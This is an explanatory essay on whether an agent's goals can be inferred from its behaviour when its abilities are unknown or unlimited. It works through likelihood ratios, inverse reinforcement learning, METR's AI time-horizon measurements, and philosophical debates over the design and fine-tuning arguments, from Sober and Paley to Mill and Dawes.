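# Identifying an agent's goals from its behaviour when its capabilities are unbounded

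## What does it mean to infer an agent's goals, and what is unbounded capability?

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve by watching what it does. An agent is anything that acts in pursuit of an aim: a person, a mouse, a machine or, if one exists, a god. People infer goals constantly and are mostly right, but the agents are usually other people, whose abilities they know fairly well. It is much less clear whether the inference still works when the agent's abilities have no known limit, or no limit at all. This problem arises in the design argument, which treats the intricacy of living things as evidence of a designer. The philosopher Elliott Sober objects that nobody has independent grounds for saying what such a designer would want or could make. Computer scientists face the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which searches for goals that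 would explain an agent's observed behaviour.

An agent that builds a bridge might want to cross the river or to decorate it, so an observer looks at the bridge's details to infer which. A flat deck of plain planks at the narrowest point suggests that the agent wants to cross, but this inference assumes that the agent could have built something more decorative. If it can only work with planks, it might have built the same bridge as decoration.

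### Likelihoods and odds

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, written P(O | H). It is easy to confuse with P(H | O), the probability of the hypothesis given the observation, but the two can differ greatly. For example, if H is that someone won a lottery and O is that they bought a ticket, P(O | H) is close to 1 and P(H | O) is close to 0.

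According to the law of likelihood, an observation O favours hypothesis H₁ over hypothesis H₂ exactly when O is more probable under H₁ than under H₂. The likelihood ratio, P(O | H₁) / P(O | H₂), measures how strongly O favours H₁. If the ratio is 1, O favours neither hypothesis.

Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that an agent that wants to cross would build a plain plank bridge with probability 0.6, and an agent that wants to decorate would do so with probability 0.1. (The two numbers need not add up to 1, because each holds under a different supposition.) The ratio is 6 in favour of crossing. To get from there to a verdict on what the agent probably wants, the observer needs Bayes's theorem:

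P(H | O) = P(O | H) × P(H) / P(O)

Write this out for both goals and divide one line by the other. P(O) cancels, which leaves a simple rule:

odds after the observation = likelihood ratio × odds before it

If the observer thought the two goals equally probable beforehand, the odds are now 6 to 1 for crossing, or a probability of about 86%. If decorators instead outnumber crossers by 20 to 1 on this river, the odds for crossing become 6 × 1/20 = 0.3, a probability of about 23%. Decoration is then more than three times as probable as crossing, even though the bridge and the likelihood ratio are the same.

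A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses but does not, by itself, determine how probable either one is. Suppose a third hypothesis is that the agent wants exactly these forty planks, in this order, at this spot. If the agent is able to carry this out, the hypothesis has a likelihood of 1, higher than either of the others. This is a tailor-made goal, defined to fit what the agent did, and it predicts nothing further. The law of likelihood still ranks it first, and only a low prior probability can make it less probable than the others. An observer can estimate priors for a familiar kind of agent by counting past cases, but there may be no past cases to count for an agent unlike any seen before.

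### Goals as reward functions

IRL states the same problem in a form that allows proofs. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an environment by the states an agent can be in, the actions open to it, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count than earlier ones. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. Other versions assign numbers to actions as well. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state.

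Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that collects a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Amin and Singh credit to Ng and Russell, infers the reward function from behaviour. In its basic form, the observer knows the environment, sees an optimal policy for it, and asks which reward function makes that policy optimal.

The river example can be turned into a toy environment, again made up for illustration, with three states: the agent is on the near bank with no bridge, on the near bank with a bridge, or on the far bank with a bridge. The crosser's reward function gives 1 to the far bank and 0 to everything else. The decorator's gives 1 to both states that contain a bridge. Starting with no bridge, each agent's best action is to build one, so an observer who leaves when the bridge is finished can't tell which agent it was.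 An observer who stays can rule out the crosser's reward function if the agent remains on the near bank permanently. But if the agent walks across, both reward functions still fit, because the decorator gets the same reward on either bank.

A goal is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. It is partially identifiable if even unlimited data could only narrow it to a set of goals, as with the agent that walked across. Amin and Singh work with such a set, the reward functions consistent with what the observer has seen, and note that it may be infinite in a single fixed environment. They count reward functions that differ only in their units and zero point as the same goal, because these lead to the same choices in every environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. "Uniquely" therefore means unique apart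 from such differences.

Behaviour that fits two goals can still be more likely under one of them. Suppose the decorator tosses a coin whenever two actions are equally good. It then walks across with probability 0.5, while the crosser does so with probability 1. Seeing the walk therefore favours crossing by a likelihood ratio of 2, even though it rules out neither goal. How much an observer can conclude also depends on how much of the policy they see. Amin and Singh distinguish between seeing the whole policy, including what the agent would do in states it never reaches, and the more realistic case of seeing only trajectories, which are the sequences of states and actions that actually occur.

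### Whether there is an agent, what it wants, what it will do

Asking whether there is an agent at all is easily confused with asking what its goals are, and we can't answer the first question without considering the agent's goals. A trunk lying across a stream may have been placed there as a bridge or left by a storm. To compare these explanations, we need the probability of finding the trunk there if an agent exists, which we can't estimate without some idea of what the agent would want and could lift.

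Inferring what an agent wants is different from predicting what it will do next. An observer who has noticed that an agent always builds bridges at a river's narrowest point can predict where the next one will go without any view about why the agent builds them. Amin and Singh remark that earlier work accepted that IRL has no unique answer and ended up aiming to mimic or predict behaviour. They call that a perfectly reasonable objective but want the reward function itself, partly because it can carry over to new settings. If the next river has a ferry, an agent that builds bridges to get across will take the ferry and build nothing, while one that builds them as decoration will build as before. An observer who had learned only the habit would predict a bridge in both cases and couldn't tell which prediction was wrong.

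### Three senses of "unbounded"

"Unbounded capability" can mean at least three things, and they affect the observer differently.

The weakest is an **unknown ceiling**: the observer has no justified upper limit on what the agent can do. This is a fact about the observer's knowledge, and the agent itself may be quite feeble. It only ever takes information away. The likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.1 above took some particular range of skills for granted, and with other skills (the figures are again invented) the same bridge supports quite different conclusions:

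- If the agent can only lay planks, a decorator builds a plank bridge with probability 0.5, say, against the crosser's 0.6. The ratio falls to 1.2 and the bridge is almost no evidence.
- If it can also carve marble, a decorator would hardly ever settle for planks. Put that at 0.02, and the ratio rises to 30 in favour of crossing.
- If it can handle only planks but can fly, a crosser has little use for a bridge. With 0.01 for the crosser and 0.5 for the decorator, the observation now favours decoration by 50 to 1.

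A goal has a definite likelihood only when paired with an ability, so Sober takes the goal-ability pair as his unit of analysis. An observer who does not know which of these abilities the agent has cannot tell which hypothesis about its goal the bridge supports.

An agent has **unlimited power** if it can bring about any possible outcome. An observer can therefore rule out inability as the reason such an agent left something unchanged. But the observer loses the most familiar way to infer a goal, which is to look at the means used to reach it. People see a ladder against a wall and infer that someone wants to get onto the roof. An agent with unlimited power could be on the roof without using a ladder, so there may be no such means to observe.

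**Perfect optimisation** means that the agent always takes the best available action for its goal, without error or false belief, so every action is evidence about that goal. A fallible agent that wants to cross a river might sit on the near bank because it has fallen asleep or wrongly thinks the bridge is unsafe, but a perfect optimiser with the same goal would never sit there, so seeing it do so rules that goal out. However, a perfect optimiser makes no mistakes to learn from. If a fallible agent makes mistakes often when little is at stake and rarely when much is, the pattern is evidence of how much it cares about each thing. A perfect optimiser picks the better option every time, however slight its preference, so its choices show no such pattern.

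None of the three senses implies the others. A program that never makes a mistake at noughts and crosses is a perfect optimiser, but it can act on only nine squares. An agent with unlimited power might still bring about the wrong outcome because it has a false belief about which one would satisfy it. An argument that holds for one sense therefore has to be made separately for the others.

### The ceiling in present AI measurement

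The unknown ceiling matters in practice to anyone who tests AI systems. The organisation METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures AI agents' time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an AI agent has an even chance of success. METR times paid, skilled professionals on most of the tasks and runs the agent six times on each task. It then fits a curve to the agent's success rate against human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

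The method needs tasks that the agent fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, writes that METR brackets a model's ability between what it can solve and what it cannot, and that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest problems in the suite. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Even after METR enlarged its suite in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took 8 hours or more (METR, 2026). The human completion times are also noisy. In March, METR (2026) wrote that correcting for this noise might lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but that it could not rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%. On 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current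 suite.

That notice applies to the old suite. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in reporting that the newest models have a time horizon of about a work week, and adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Both accounts are second-hand, but if they are right, METR has raised the limit of what it can measure, partly by relying on estimated human times.

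Present systems have limits, so unlimited power and perfect optimisation are idealisations, useful for working out what would follow from them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November on the company's own use of coding agents, estimates that in October the agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, but even a large error in that adjustment would leave these agents far from perfect.

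A record of failures like this shows the limits of an agent's capabilities only on average. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded on 79% of the work of monitoring training runs and on 25% of the work of writing code for serving models. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within METR's own suite, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some failures also come from the test set-up, which is why METR tunes the software around each model and checks whether the model had enough computing power. An average over other tasks therefore can't establish whether a particular agent could have carved marble at a particular river, which we need to know to explain why it built with planks.

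## Why would a designer without limits be harder to predict?

A limited agent has few ways to pursue any goal, so an observer who knows its goal and its limits can often guess what it will do. An agent without limits has countless ways, so knowing its goal is much less help in predicting which one it will choose. Sober uses this point in his critique of the design argument, published as an essay in 2003 and followed by a short book, *The Design Argument* (2018). He asks whether there is evidence that a designer exists, but most of his reasoning also applies when an agent is known to exist and only its goal is in question.

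### From a watch to a watchmaker

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Arguments for God's Existence* gives two classic statements of the design argument. Cleanthes, a character in David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, calls the world one great machine made up of smaller machines and concludes that its author has something like a human mind. William Paley, in *Natural Theology* (1802), imagines finding a watch on a heath. He argues that it must have had a maker because its parts work together for a purpose, and he applies the same reasoning to the eye.

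Sober restates this as a comparison of likelihoods. Let O be the observation that the eye has the particular features it has, Design the hypothesis that an intelligent designer made it, and Chance the hypothesis that a mindless random process did. (Natural selection is not a random process in this sense, and Sober treats it as a separate hypothesis.) His argument then runs:

1. O favours Design over Chance only if P(O | Design) is greater than P(O | Chance).
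2. P(O | Design) depends on what the designer would want and what it could do.
3. Claims about those wants and abilities need support that comes neither from O nor from assuming that Design is true.
4. Nobody has such support for a designer of living things.
5. So nobody is in a position to say that O favours Design over Chance.

An outcome that is improbable under Chance is evidence of a designer only if design would have made it more probable, since improbable things happen by chance all the time. Donahue (2024), in *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning*, illustrates this with a poker example from the philosopher Michael Rota. Any particular series of three hands is as improbable as any other. Players get suspicious when a dealer draws three royal flushes, but not three worthless hands, because they know which cards a cheat would pick. If they had no idea what cheats want, the royal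 flushes would be no more suspicious than the worthless hands.

What, then, is the probability that a designer would make the eye as it is? A designer that wanted animals to see, and could shape living tissue, might well make it. One that wanted them blind would not. Sober therefore breaks Design down into goal-ability pairs. Writing GA₁, GA₂ and so on for the pairs:

P(O | Design) = Σᵢ P(O | Design & GAᵢ) × P(GAᵢ | Design)

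For each pair, this multiplies the probability that such a designer would make this eye by a weight, which is the probability that the designer is of that kind. Adding up the results gives a weighted average. Suppose there are only two possible pairs. A designer that wants animals to see would make this eye with probability 0.3, and one that enjoys watching them stumble would do so with probability 0.0001. P(O | Design) then lies between 0.0001 and 0.3, depending on the weights. Without them, an observer can't say whether O is more probable under Design than under a rival that gives it a probability of 0.01.

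Sober doesn't require anyone to know which pair is correct. He recalls a story from the biologist John Maynard Smith, who inspected a warehouse of captured German equipment during the Second World War. Maynard Smith often had no idea what a machine was for, but he never doubted that somebody had designed it. The machines had what looked like switches, dials and gauges, which human engineers put on all sorts of things. So he could tell that the sum was not tiny without knowing which of its terms was the true one. Paley's reader can do the same for a watch. Sober thinks nobody can do it for the eye, because a maker of organisms would be radically unlike the makers we know.

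### Reading the goal off the object

Sober argues that an observer can't infer a designer's goals from the object without first assuming that Design is true. The inference is that the eye's designer presumably wanted an eye with the features it has, and that a designer who wanted those features and could produce them would do so with probability 1. But if there was no designer, the eye's features don't reflect anyone's goals.

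He shows what is wrong with the shortcut by using it to defend an absurd hypothesis, that electricity created the eye. This hypothesis alone gives no particular probability to the eye's features. But if we add the assumption that an eye created by electricity must have exactly the features we see, the combined hypothesis has a likelihood of 1, as high as that of the hypothesis that a designer wanted those features. Adding a similar assumption would give any hypothesis a likelihood of 1, so it can't be evidence for a particular one.

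A defender of design might say that the goal was part of the hypothesis all along. Jason Waller, whom Donahue discusses, points out that detectives don't test the hypothesis that Smith did something at the crime scene. They test the hypothesis that Smith murdered Charles. In the same way, one could test the hypothesis that there is a God who wants a universe with life in it. If this God is also omnipotent, such a universe has a probability of 1. But Donahue shows that the difficulty only moves. The new hypothesis has two parts, so its prior probability is a product:

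P(God exists and wants life) = P(God exists) × P(God wants life | God exists)

The last factor is still unknown. It was previously missing from the likelihood and is now missing from the prior. The odds after the observation depend on both, so they remain unknown too.

In Sober's view, specifying that the designer is God doesn't help either. An omnipotent God could certainly have made the eye as it is, but might not have wanted to. Sober regards omnipotence as part of the problem, and remarks that a more limited engineer "would be more predictable". Suppose an engineer wants people to know the time wherever they are, and has only brass and steel to work with. Few designs would work, so a portable clock with springs and gears is quite probable. An engineer with the same goal who could make people know the time without any device would have much less reason to build one. An omnipotent designer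 would succeed with any plan, including plans for a different eye or no eye, so omnipotence can't make the actual eye more probable than the alternatives.

### Why earlier writers kept to finite minds

Hume saw that the design argument works best for a designer who resembles us. His character Cleanthes argues by analogy that natural things resemble machines, so their causes resemble the causes of machines. Cleanthes adds that nature's designer has "much larger faculties" than people do, but the larger those faculties are, the weaker the resemblance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume argued that even the most impressive evidence could establish only finite, though perhaps enormous, power and wisdom. He also pointed out that nobody has seen other universes being made, so we have no record of what their makers tend to produce.

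The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that good explanations often go beyond what the known effects require. Newton, for example, had observations from a tiny part of the cosmos and concluded that all matter everywhere attracts all other matter. The general point is fair, but Newton's generalisation yields definite predictions about planets and tides. Going from great power to infinite power makes predictions less definite, because a designer with infinite power could have produced anything.

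In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the logician John Venn allowed inferences from an outcome to a designer only for "finite intelligences", whose aims and powers an observer might know something about. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes argued that such an inference requires an event that is very improbable without an agent, but that we could reasonably have predicted by supposing an agent with certain kinds of motives and sufficient powers. Keynes added that the result also depends on how probable such an agent was beforehand, so the structure of the eye can strengthen a case for design only if something else already supports it.

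Keynes requires only that the designer have sufficient powers. A plank bridge can be evidence of what its builder wants only if the builder can lay planks, and any ability beyond that gives the builder other things it might have done instead.

### When the agent certainly exists

Now suppose that nobody doubts the agent is there, as with the builder of the plank bridge. The comparison is no longer between design and chance but between two goals of the same agent, crossing and decoration. Each hypothesis already specifies the goal, so the sum runs only over abilities:

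P(O | goal) = Σⱼ P(O | goal & abilityⱼ) × P(abilityⱼ | goal)

The charge of circularity is much weaker here because everyone accepts that the bridge had a builder, whereas inferring a designer's wishes from the eye presupposed the designer. The observer can also watch the builder at other rivers to collect the independent evidence that Sober says is unavailable for a designer of organisms. The charge still applies to a tailor-made goal, such as wanting exactly these forty planks, which has the same flaw as the electricity hypothesis.

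The observer still doesn't know how probable the bridge is for each combination of goal and ability, or how probable each ability is. To include unlimited power among the possible abilities, we can let the invented figures of 0.6 for a crosser and 0.1 for a decorator describe a limited agent. An unlimited agent has countless other ways to reach either goal, so we can set its probability of building the plank bridge at 0.01 whichever goal it has. We also assume that the agent is equally likely to be unlimited whichever goal it has.

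If the agent is unlimited with probability 0.9, a crosser builds the bridge with probability 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.069. For a decorator the figure is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019. Dividing one by the other gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.6. The same calculation for other values gives:

| Probability that the agent is unlimited | P(bridge \| cross) | P(bridge \| decorate) | Likelihood ratio |
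|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.069 | 0.019 | 3.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.0159 | 0.0109 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The ratio falls surprisingly slowly as the observer becomes surer that the agent is unlimited. Even when the observer is 90% sure, the bridge favours crossing by more than 3 to 1. This is because the bridge is also evidence that the agent is limited, since limited agents build plank bridges far more often than unlimited ones do. If the two goals were equally probable beforehand, the probability that the agent is limited rises from 10% to about 80%. If the observer starts out 99% sure that the agent is unlimited, that probability rises only to 26%, and the bridge is weak evidence about the agent's goal. An observer who is certain from the start that the agent is unlimited can't revise that belief, and the ratio is 1.

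These results depend on the 0.01, which is a stipulation. Sober objects that nobody can justify a number like this, and small changes to it matter a great deal. Suppose an unlimited crosser would build the bridge with probability 0.001, because it can just appear on the other side, while an unlimited decorator that likes rustic things would build it with probability 0.02. If the observer is 99% sure that the agent is unlimited, the bridge now favours decoration by about 3 to 1. If the two probabilities are swapped, it favours crossing by about 13 to 1. An observer who knows only that an unlimited agent is unlikely to build this particular bridge has no way to choose among these probabilities, because all of them are small.

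If an observer can't justify the numbers, the ratio is unknown, and the observer can't say which way the odds should move, or whether they should move at all. This differs from knowing that the ratio is 1, which would leave the odds unchanged. An unknown ceiling also makes the ratio unknown. Even an observer who accepted every other figure in the table, but had no justified probability that the agent is unlimited, could only place the ratio somewhere between 1 and 6.

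An agent can also be hard to predict without hiding its goal. Suppose each of its options is split into a thousand equally likely versions, so that a crosser builds this exact bridge with probability 0.0006 and a decorator with probability 0.0001. Nobody could have predicted this bridge, but it still favours crossing by 6 to 1. Unlimited power threatens the inference because it may also remove the reasons a bridge was more likely under one goal than the other. For example, a crosser that can fly doesn't need a bridge.

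### Taking the numbers from known agents

Lydia McGrew replied to Sober in *Testability, Likelihoods, and Design* (2004) that an observer doesn't always need to know a designer's motives and abilities. If known agents make a certain kind of object fairly often, the observer can use that rate to estimate how probable such an object would be if an agent were responsible. McGrew thinks this covers irreducibly complex objects, which stop working if they lose any one part.

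Frequencies are a reasonable guide in Smith's warehouse, where the machines plainly came from human engineers. For the designer of the eye, the answer depends on which frequency one picks. People often make things with many interdependent parts, but they have never made an animal's eye from nothing. The known agents are also limited, and their limits affect the frequencies. People build so many bridges partly because they can't fly. Someone who applies the human rate to an agent of unlimited power assumes it would behave as if it had human limits. McGrew's method could therefore justify the figures of 0.6 and 0.1 for the builder at the river, which describe a limited agent, but not the 0.01.

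William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, complained that Sober has no numbers either. In *Another Way to Detect Design?*, published by Metanexus, Dembski discusses Sober's judgement that the intricacy of organisms is much more probable under design than under pure chance. He observes that Sober supports this only with inequalities, and says that they express only how plausible Sober finds each hypothesis. The law of likelihood requires only an inequality, so Sober doesn't need precise figures, but he does need grounds for the inequality. Without them, Dembski's complaint is hard to answer. In his later essay, Sober in effect concedes that there are none for organisms, since he denies that anyone has grounds for ranking design above chance.

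Boudry and Leuridan argue in *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (online 2022) that Sober demands too much, because his restriction on added assumptions would commit him to rejecting everyday reasoning that is clearly valid. In a made-up case that might be a problem for Sober, a woman comes home to find her back door broken and one drawer emptied. She concludes from the same scene both that there was an intruder and that the intruder wanted something in the drawer.

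Sober could answer that the homeowner's assumptions have independent support, because she already knows that burglars want valuables, search drawers and can break locks. But if she finds that someone has arranged all her books by colour, she will still conclude that the intruder wanted them that way, though she has never heard of a burglar with this goal. She can rely on general knowledge of what people can do and the odd things they sometimes care about. Boudry and Leuridan are right that requiring independent evidence for the specific goal is too strict. If Sober asks only for enough background knowledge to show that the sum isn't tiny, as he does in the warehouse case, he can accept her conclusion. Neither version of the rule helps with an agent about which we have no background knowledge.

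Boudry and Leuridan agree that the design argument fails, but they blame its conflict with the evidence and its lack of unification, which roughly means explaining many facts with few assumptions. Unification gives an observer a reason to distrust goals tailored to a single case. The goal of crossing rivers can explain bridges at ten of them, while the goal of putting forty planks in a particular place has to be replaced at each river. The broader goal's advantage shrinks as the agent's power grows. An agent that can do anything might build a bridge at one river, fly over the next and drain the third. The goal of crossing still explains all three actions, but an observer could have predicted little of this behaviour from it.

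Sebastian Lutz (2011) argues in *On Likelihoodism and Intelligent Design* that Sober relies on a contentious hidden premise. Sober holds that a theory without predictions is untestable, and that criticising a rival theory doesn't confirm one's own unless further assumptions connect the two. Lutz finds both claims plausible in general, but argues that neither holds for intelligent design and evolutionary theory if one judges by likelihoods alone and grants Sober's assumptions. In a forthcoming chapter, *Intelligent Design Testability and Heuristics*, he agrees with Sober that a theory should be tested by what it implies about observations. He finds intelligent design untestable by that standard, and says that its proponents could make it testable only by specifying the designer. His disagreement with Sober seems to be about whether likelihoods capture the objection, since both think that an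 unspecified designer predicts nothing.

### What if the stars spelled out a creed?

Several philosophers argue that Sober's scepticism would lead to conclusions we should reject. They focus mainly on the fine-tuning argument, a version of the design argument based on physics. The constants in the laws of nature seem to fall within a narrow range that allows life, and defenders take this as evidence for God. Sceptics reply that nobody can say how probable it is that God would make such a universe.

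Donahue collects several responses to this kind of scepticism. John Hawthorne and Yoav Isaacs say that it would look foolish given truly spectacular evidence, such as the stars moving to spell out the Nicene Creed in English, or every molecule turning out to carry the opening of John's Gospel. It would be unreasonable to refuse to draw any conclusion on the ground that nobody knows whether God would do such a thing. Luke Barnes uses this as a test, rejecting any objection to the fine-tuning argument that would also defeat an argument from evidence like this. Roger White argues more generally that if people had no idea what an agent capable of creating life would prefer, nothing that such an agent did could be evidence that it exists.

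Neil Manson replies that a sceptic can doubt one claim about God's preferences without doubting all of them. Donahue agrees in principle but says it depends on the sceptic's reasons. Manson also argues that God's mind differs so much from ours that we can't judge what God would be likely to create, or whether God would create at all. That reason would apply to a creed written in the stars as much as to physical constants, so a sceptic who wants to accept the creed as evidence needs a narrower reason.

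There may be a relevant difference between the creed and the physical constants. The creed is a human text in a human language, and anyone who reads it knows what such texts are for. An agent that wanted people to notice it would have good reason to use something they could read. Physical constants don't resemble anything people use to communicate, so an observer could trust the inference from the creed and still doubt the one from the constants. The creed is convincing because we can guess something about its author's aims, which fits Sober's view quite well.

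Donahue thinks the argument from spectacular evidence shows only that ignorance of God's preferences doesn't always prevent a reasonable guess about what God would do. It doesn't show that God would probably make a universe with life, because the probability might be extremely small rather than unknowable. He also suggests that sceptics may mean only that nobody has yet given a good argument for any particular value of that probability, which is a more modest claim than their critics suppose.

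The argument is also limited when the question is what the agent wants. If the stars did spell out the creed, it would be hard to deny that some agent was responsible. But the agent might have written it because it wanted people to believe the truth, because it wanted obedience, or as a joke. As in the warehouse, an observer can be confident that there was a designer and still have little idea of its purpose. White's point that total ignorance would make every possible act useless as evidence also applies to goals. We therefore need some knowledge of the agent to infer what it wants, but we may not have enough to tell these three motives apart.

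### Counting the options

Manson has another argument, which relies on the sheer number of things that an omnipotent being could do. If there is no reason to think that God prefers one kind of universe to another, he says, the probability that God would create a finely tuned universe with life is a fraction:

number of ways God could create such a universe / total number of ways God could create a universe

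The denominator is enormous because, as Donahue explains the argument, God could make minds without bodies, or keep living bodies going by miracle in a universe whose laws would otherwise kill them. So even a God who wants living things doesn't need fine-tuning. Nobody knows how large the denominator is, so the value of the fraction is also unknown.

Donahue answers with a parody that divides the number of ways God could reveal himself in the stars by the number of ways he could reveal himself at all. That denominator is also huge and unknown, so the same reasoning would stop a creed written in the stars from being evidence. The parody works against anyone who thinks that a large number of options settles the matter without other assumptions.

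The formula is even less suited to comparing goals. It treats every option as equally probable because it assumes God has no reason to prefer one to another, but a goal is such a reason. If an observer counted every option equally whatever the agent wanted, the bridge would be equally probable under each goal and the likelihood ratio would be 1, but only because the method ignored the goals. Manson's examples of what God could do instead pose a more serious problem than his formula. Each describes a way to reach a goal without doing what we observed, and an unlimited agent may have more of these alternatives for one goal than for another.

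### Can objective value replace knowledge of the agent?

Barnes estimates that, if there is no God, the probability of a universe fit for life is 1 in 10¹³⁶. The fine-tuning argument can therefore favour design even if the probability that a designer would make such a universe is only one in a trillion.

Defenders of design have to offer some positive reason to expect life from a designer. Some writers conclude that design must be the better explanation, because the probability that God would want life could not be as low as the probability of life by chance. Donahue rejects this reasoning with the example of a lottery. His chance of winning is tiny if the draw is random, but it doesn't follow that he would be more likely to win if God exists, since he has no reason to think that God wants him in particular to win.

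Barnes tries to estimate how likely a designer is to aim for intelligent life by counting the reasons it could have for making a universe. If there are *n* possible reasons, and one is to bring about intelligent life, the probability that the designer acts on that one is at least 1/*n*. Design would lose its advantage only if there were something like 10¹³⁶ reasons. Donahue replies that the number of reasons is infinite. A designer might want black holes, or exactly three electrons, or a universe that just misses being able to support life. He borrows Philip Goff's imagined example, in which a slightly stronger nuclear force would give a universe with precisely 10⁸⁰ neutrons. Every setting of the constants is finely tuned for something, so Barnes has to say why life is a more plausible aim than the rest.

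Donahue, following Rota and Goff, appeals to objective value. On this view, the existence of rational, embodied beings is good in itself, and a universe of three iron atoms has no comparable value. Rota adds a principle about agents. If we can see a powerful reason for an agent to do something, and no similarly powerful reason against it, we should assign a non-negligible probability to the agent doing it. The value of life is a powerful reason for a designer to make a universe that can support it, so the probability that a designer would do this is not negligible, even if we know nothing else about the designer.

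Someone who doubts that objective values exist could still accept the conclusion. Donahue points out that if there is a one-in-a-billion chance that they exist, and a one-in-a-billion chance that a designer would then make life, the combined chance is 1 in 10¹⁸, which is still vastly more than 1 in 10¹³⁶. Another objection, which raises the problem of evil, is that the world's suffering might outweigh its value, but Donahue thinks the argument requires only that it might not.

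He has more trouble with the suggestion that a cosmic mind might simply like universes with three iron atoms. He argues that this objection must be wrong, but admits that it is hard to say exactly where. If astronomers found the first thousand digits of π in the temperature variations of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, he says we would infer an intelligent source, presumably because π is objectively significant. We would do so without worrying that a cosmic mind might not care about mathematics. He thinks a universe with objectively valuable contents supports the same inference.

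The thought experiment comes from the physicists Stephen Hsu and Anthony Zee, who ask how a designer would send a message if it wanted us to know that someone had created the universe on purpose, so they have already assumed its goal. The digits of π are a sensible choice for an agent that wants mathematically educated readers to notice them, and much less probable from one that wants to stay hidden. The example shows how well an inference works once we suppose something about what the agent wants, but it doesn't show that an unfamiliar agent would want what is objectively valuable.

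Defenders can avoid the difficulty by making goodness part of the hypothesis. If God is by definition perfectly good, and conscious life is a great good, it isn't absurdly improbable that God would create conscious life. Manson objects that a God of infinite value would have no reason to create anything, because adding to an infinite value doesn't increase it. Donahue replies that God might create people for their own benefit rather than to increase total value. This seems a good answer, since a generous person doesn't usually give in order to maximise value in the world.

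But the definition already includes most of what an observer of goals would want to find out. A defender of fine-tuning can fairly test the hypothesis of a good God against that of no God, but an observer at the river is asking which goal the agent has and can't assume the answer. Rota's principle at most makes a valuable goal somewhat more probable in advance. The observer also lacks the enormous margin that made rough estimates good enough for fine-tuning, where an error of a factor of a trillion would leave the conclusion unchanged. If the observer is certain that the bridge's builder is unlimited, changing the figures from 0.01 for a crosser and 0.005 for a decorator to 0.005 and 0.01 would reverse the conclusion, and objective value gives no reason to prefer either pair.

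## Does unlimited power let us read goals from the outcome?

An unlimited agent's methods are hard to predict, but its results may be easier to interpret. If a lawn is full of moss, the gardener may like moss, or may have tried and failed to remove it. But a gardener who could have any lawn just by choosing it can't have failed, so she must either like the moss or not mind it.

Suppose an agent can bring about any possible outcome, knows exactly what each one would involve, and acts on its preferences. If u measures how much the agent values an outcome, then the outcome it produces, w*, satisfies:

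u(w*) ≥ u(w) for every possible outcome w

An observer who sees w* can rule out any goal under which another outcome would have been better, because the agent could not have missed that outcome through accident or inability. If there are a million possible outcomes and the agent's ranking has no ties, this rules out all but one in a million of the possible rankings. But the observer learns nothing about how the agent ranks the other outcomes.

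### Means and obstacles

John Stuart Mill argued in *Theism*, one of his *Three Essays on Religion* (1874), that every sign of design in nature is evidence against an omnipotent designer. He reasoned that the contrivances defenders of design admire in nature adapt means to ends, and only an agent with limited power needs means. People use machinery to move their arms only when paralysis stops them from moving them directly. Even a skilful choice of means is no sign of omnipotence, because an omnipotent agent could have made any other means work just as well.

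Mill considers the reply that God used contrivances to leave traces of his work for people to find. Mill answers that an omnipotent God who wanted people to know of him could simply have made them aware, and could have left them with exactly as much doubt as he liked. Others reply that God must have put off one good thing for the sake of a better one. Mill answers that "Omnipotence could have made the objects compatible." If two good things conflict in a world with an omnipotent maker, the maker must have wanted them to conflict. An observer therefore can't blame a flaw in the work on the materials, as they could with a limited builder, because an omnipotent builder chose the materials too.

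Mill's point about means is weaker if the agent values the process. Someone who could take the lift may climb the stairs because she enjoys it. Similarly, an omnipotent designer may have wanted eyes with lenses for their own sake, in which case the lens is part of the intended outcome. So contrivance, like the plank bridge, is evidence of limited power but not proof of it.

The philosopher Gregory Dawes uses a similar idea to answer Sober. John Danaher's *Potential Theistic Explanations* (2010) summarises part of Dawes's book *Theism and Explanation*. According to this summary, Dawes agrees that we shouldn't invent divine intentions to fit the facts, but he thinks we have independent grounds for expecting some things of God. We can assume that any rational agent's action fits its beliefs and desires, is likely to work, and takes no more time and effort than necessary. We can assume more about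 God, who never acts on a false belief, is never weak-willed, and can choose any logically possible option or simply will the result. Dawes concludes that God would use the best possible means to achieve whatever he wanted.

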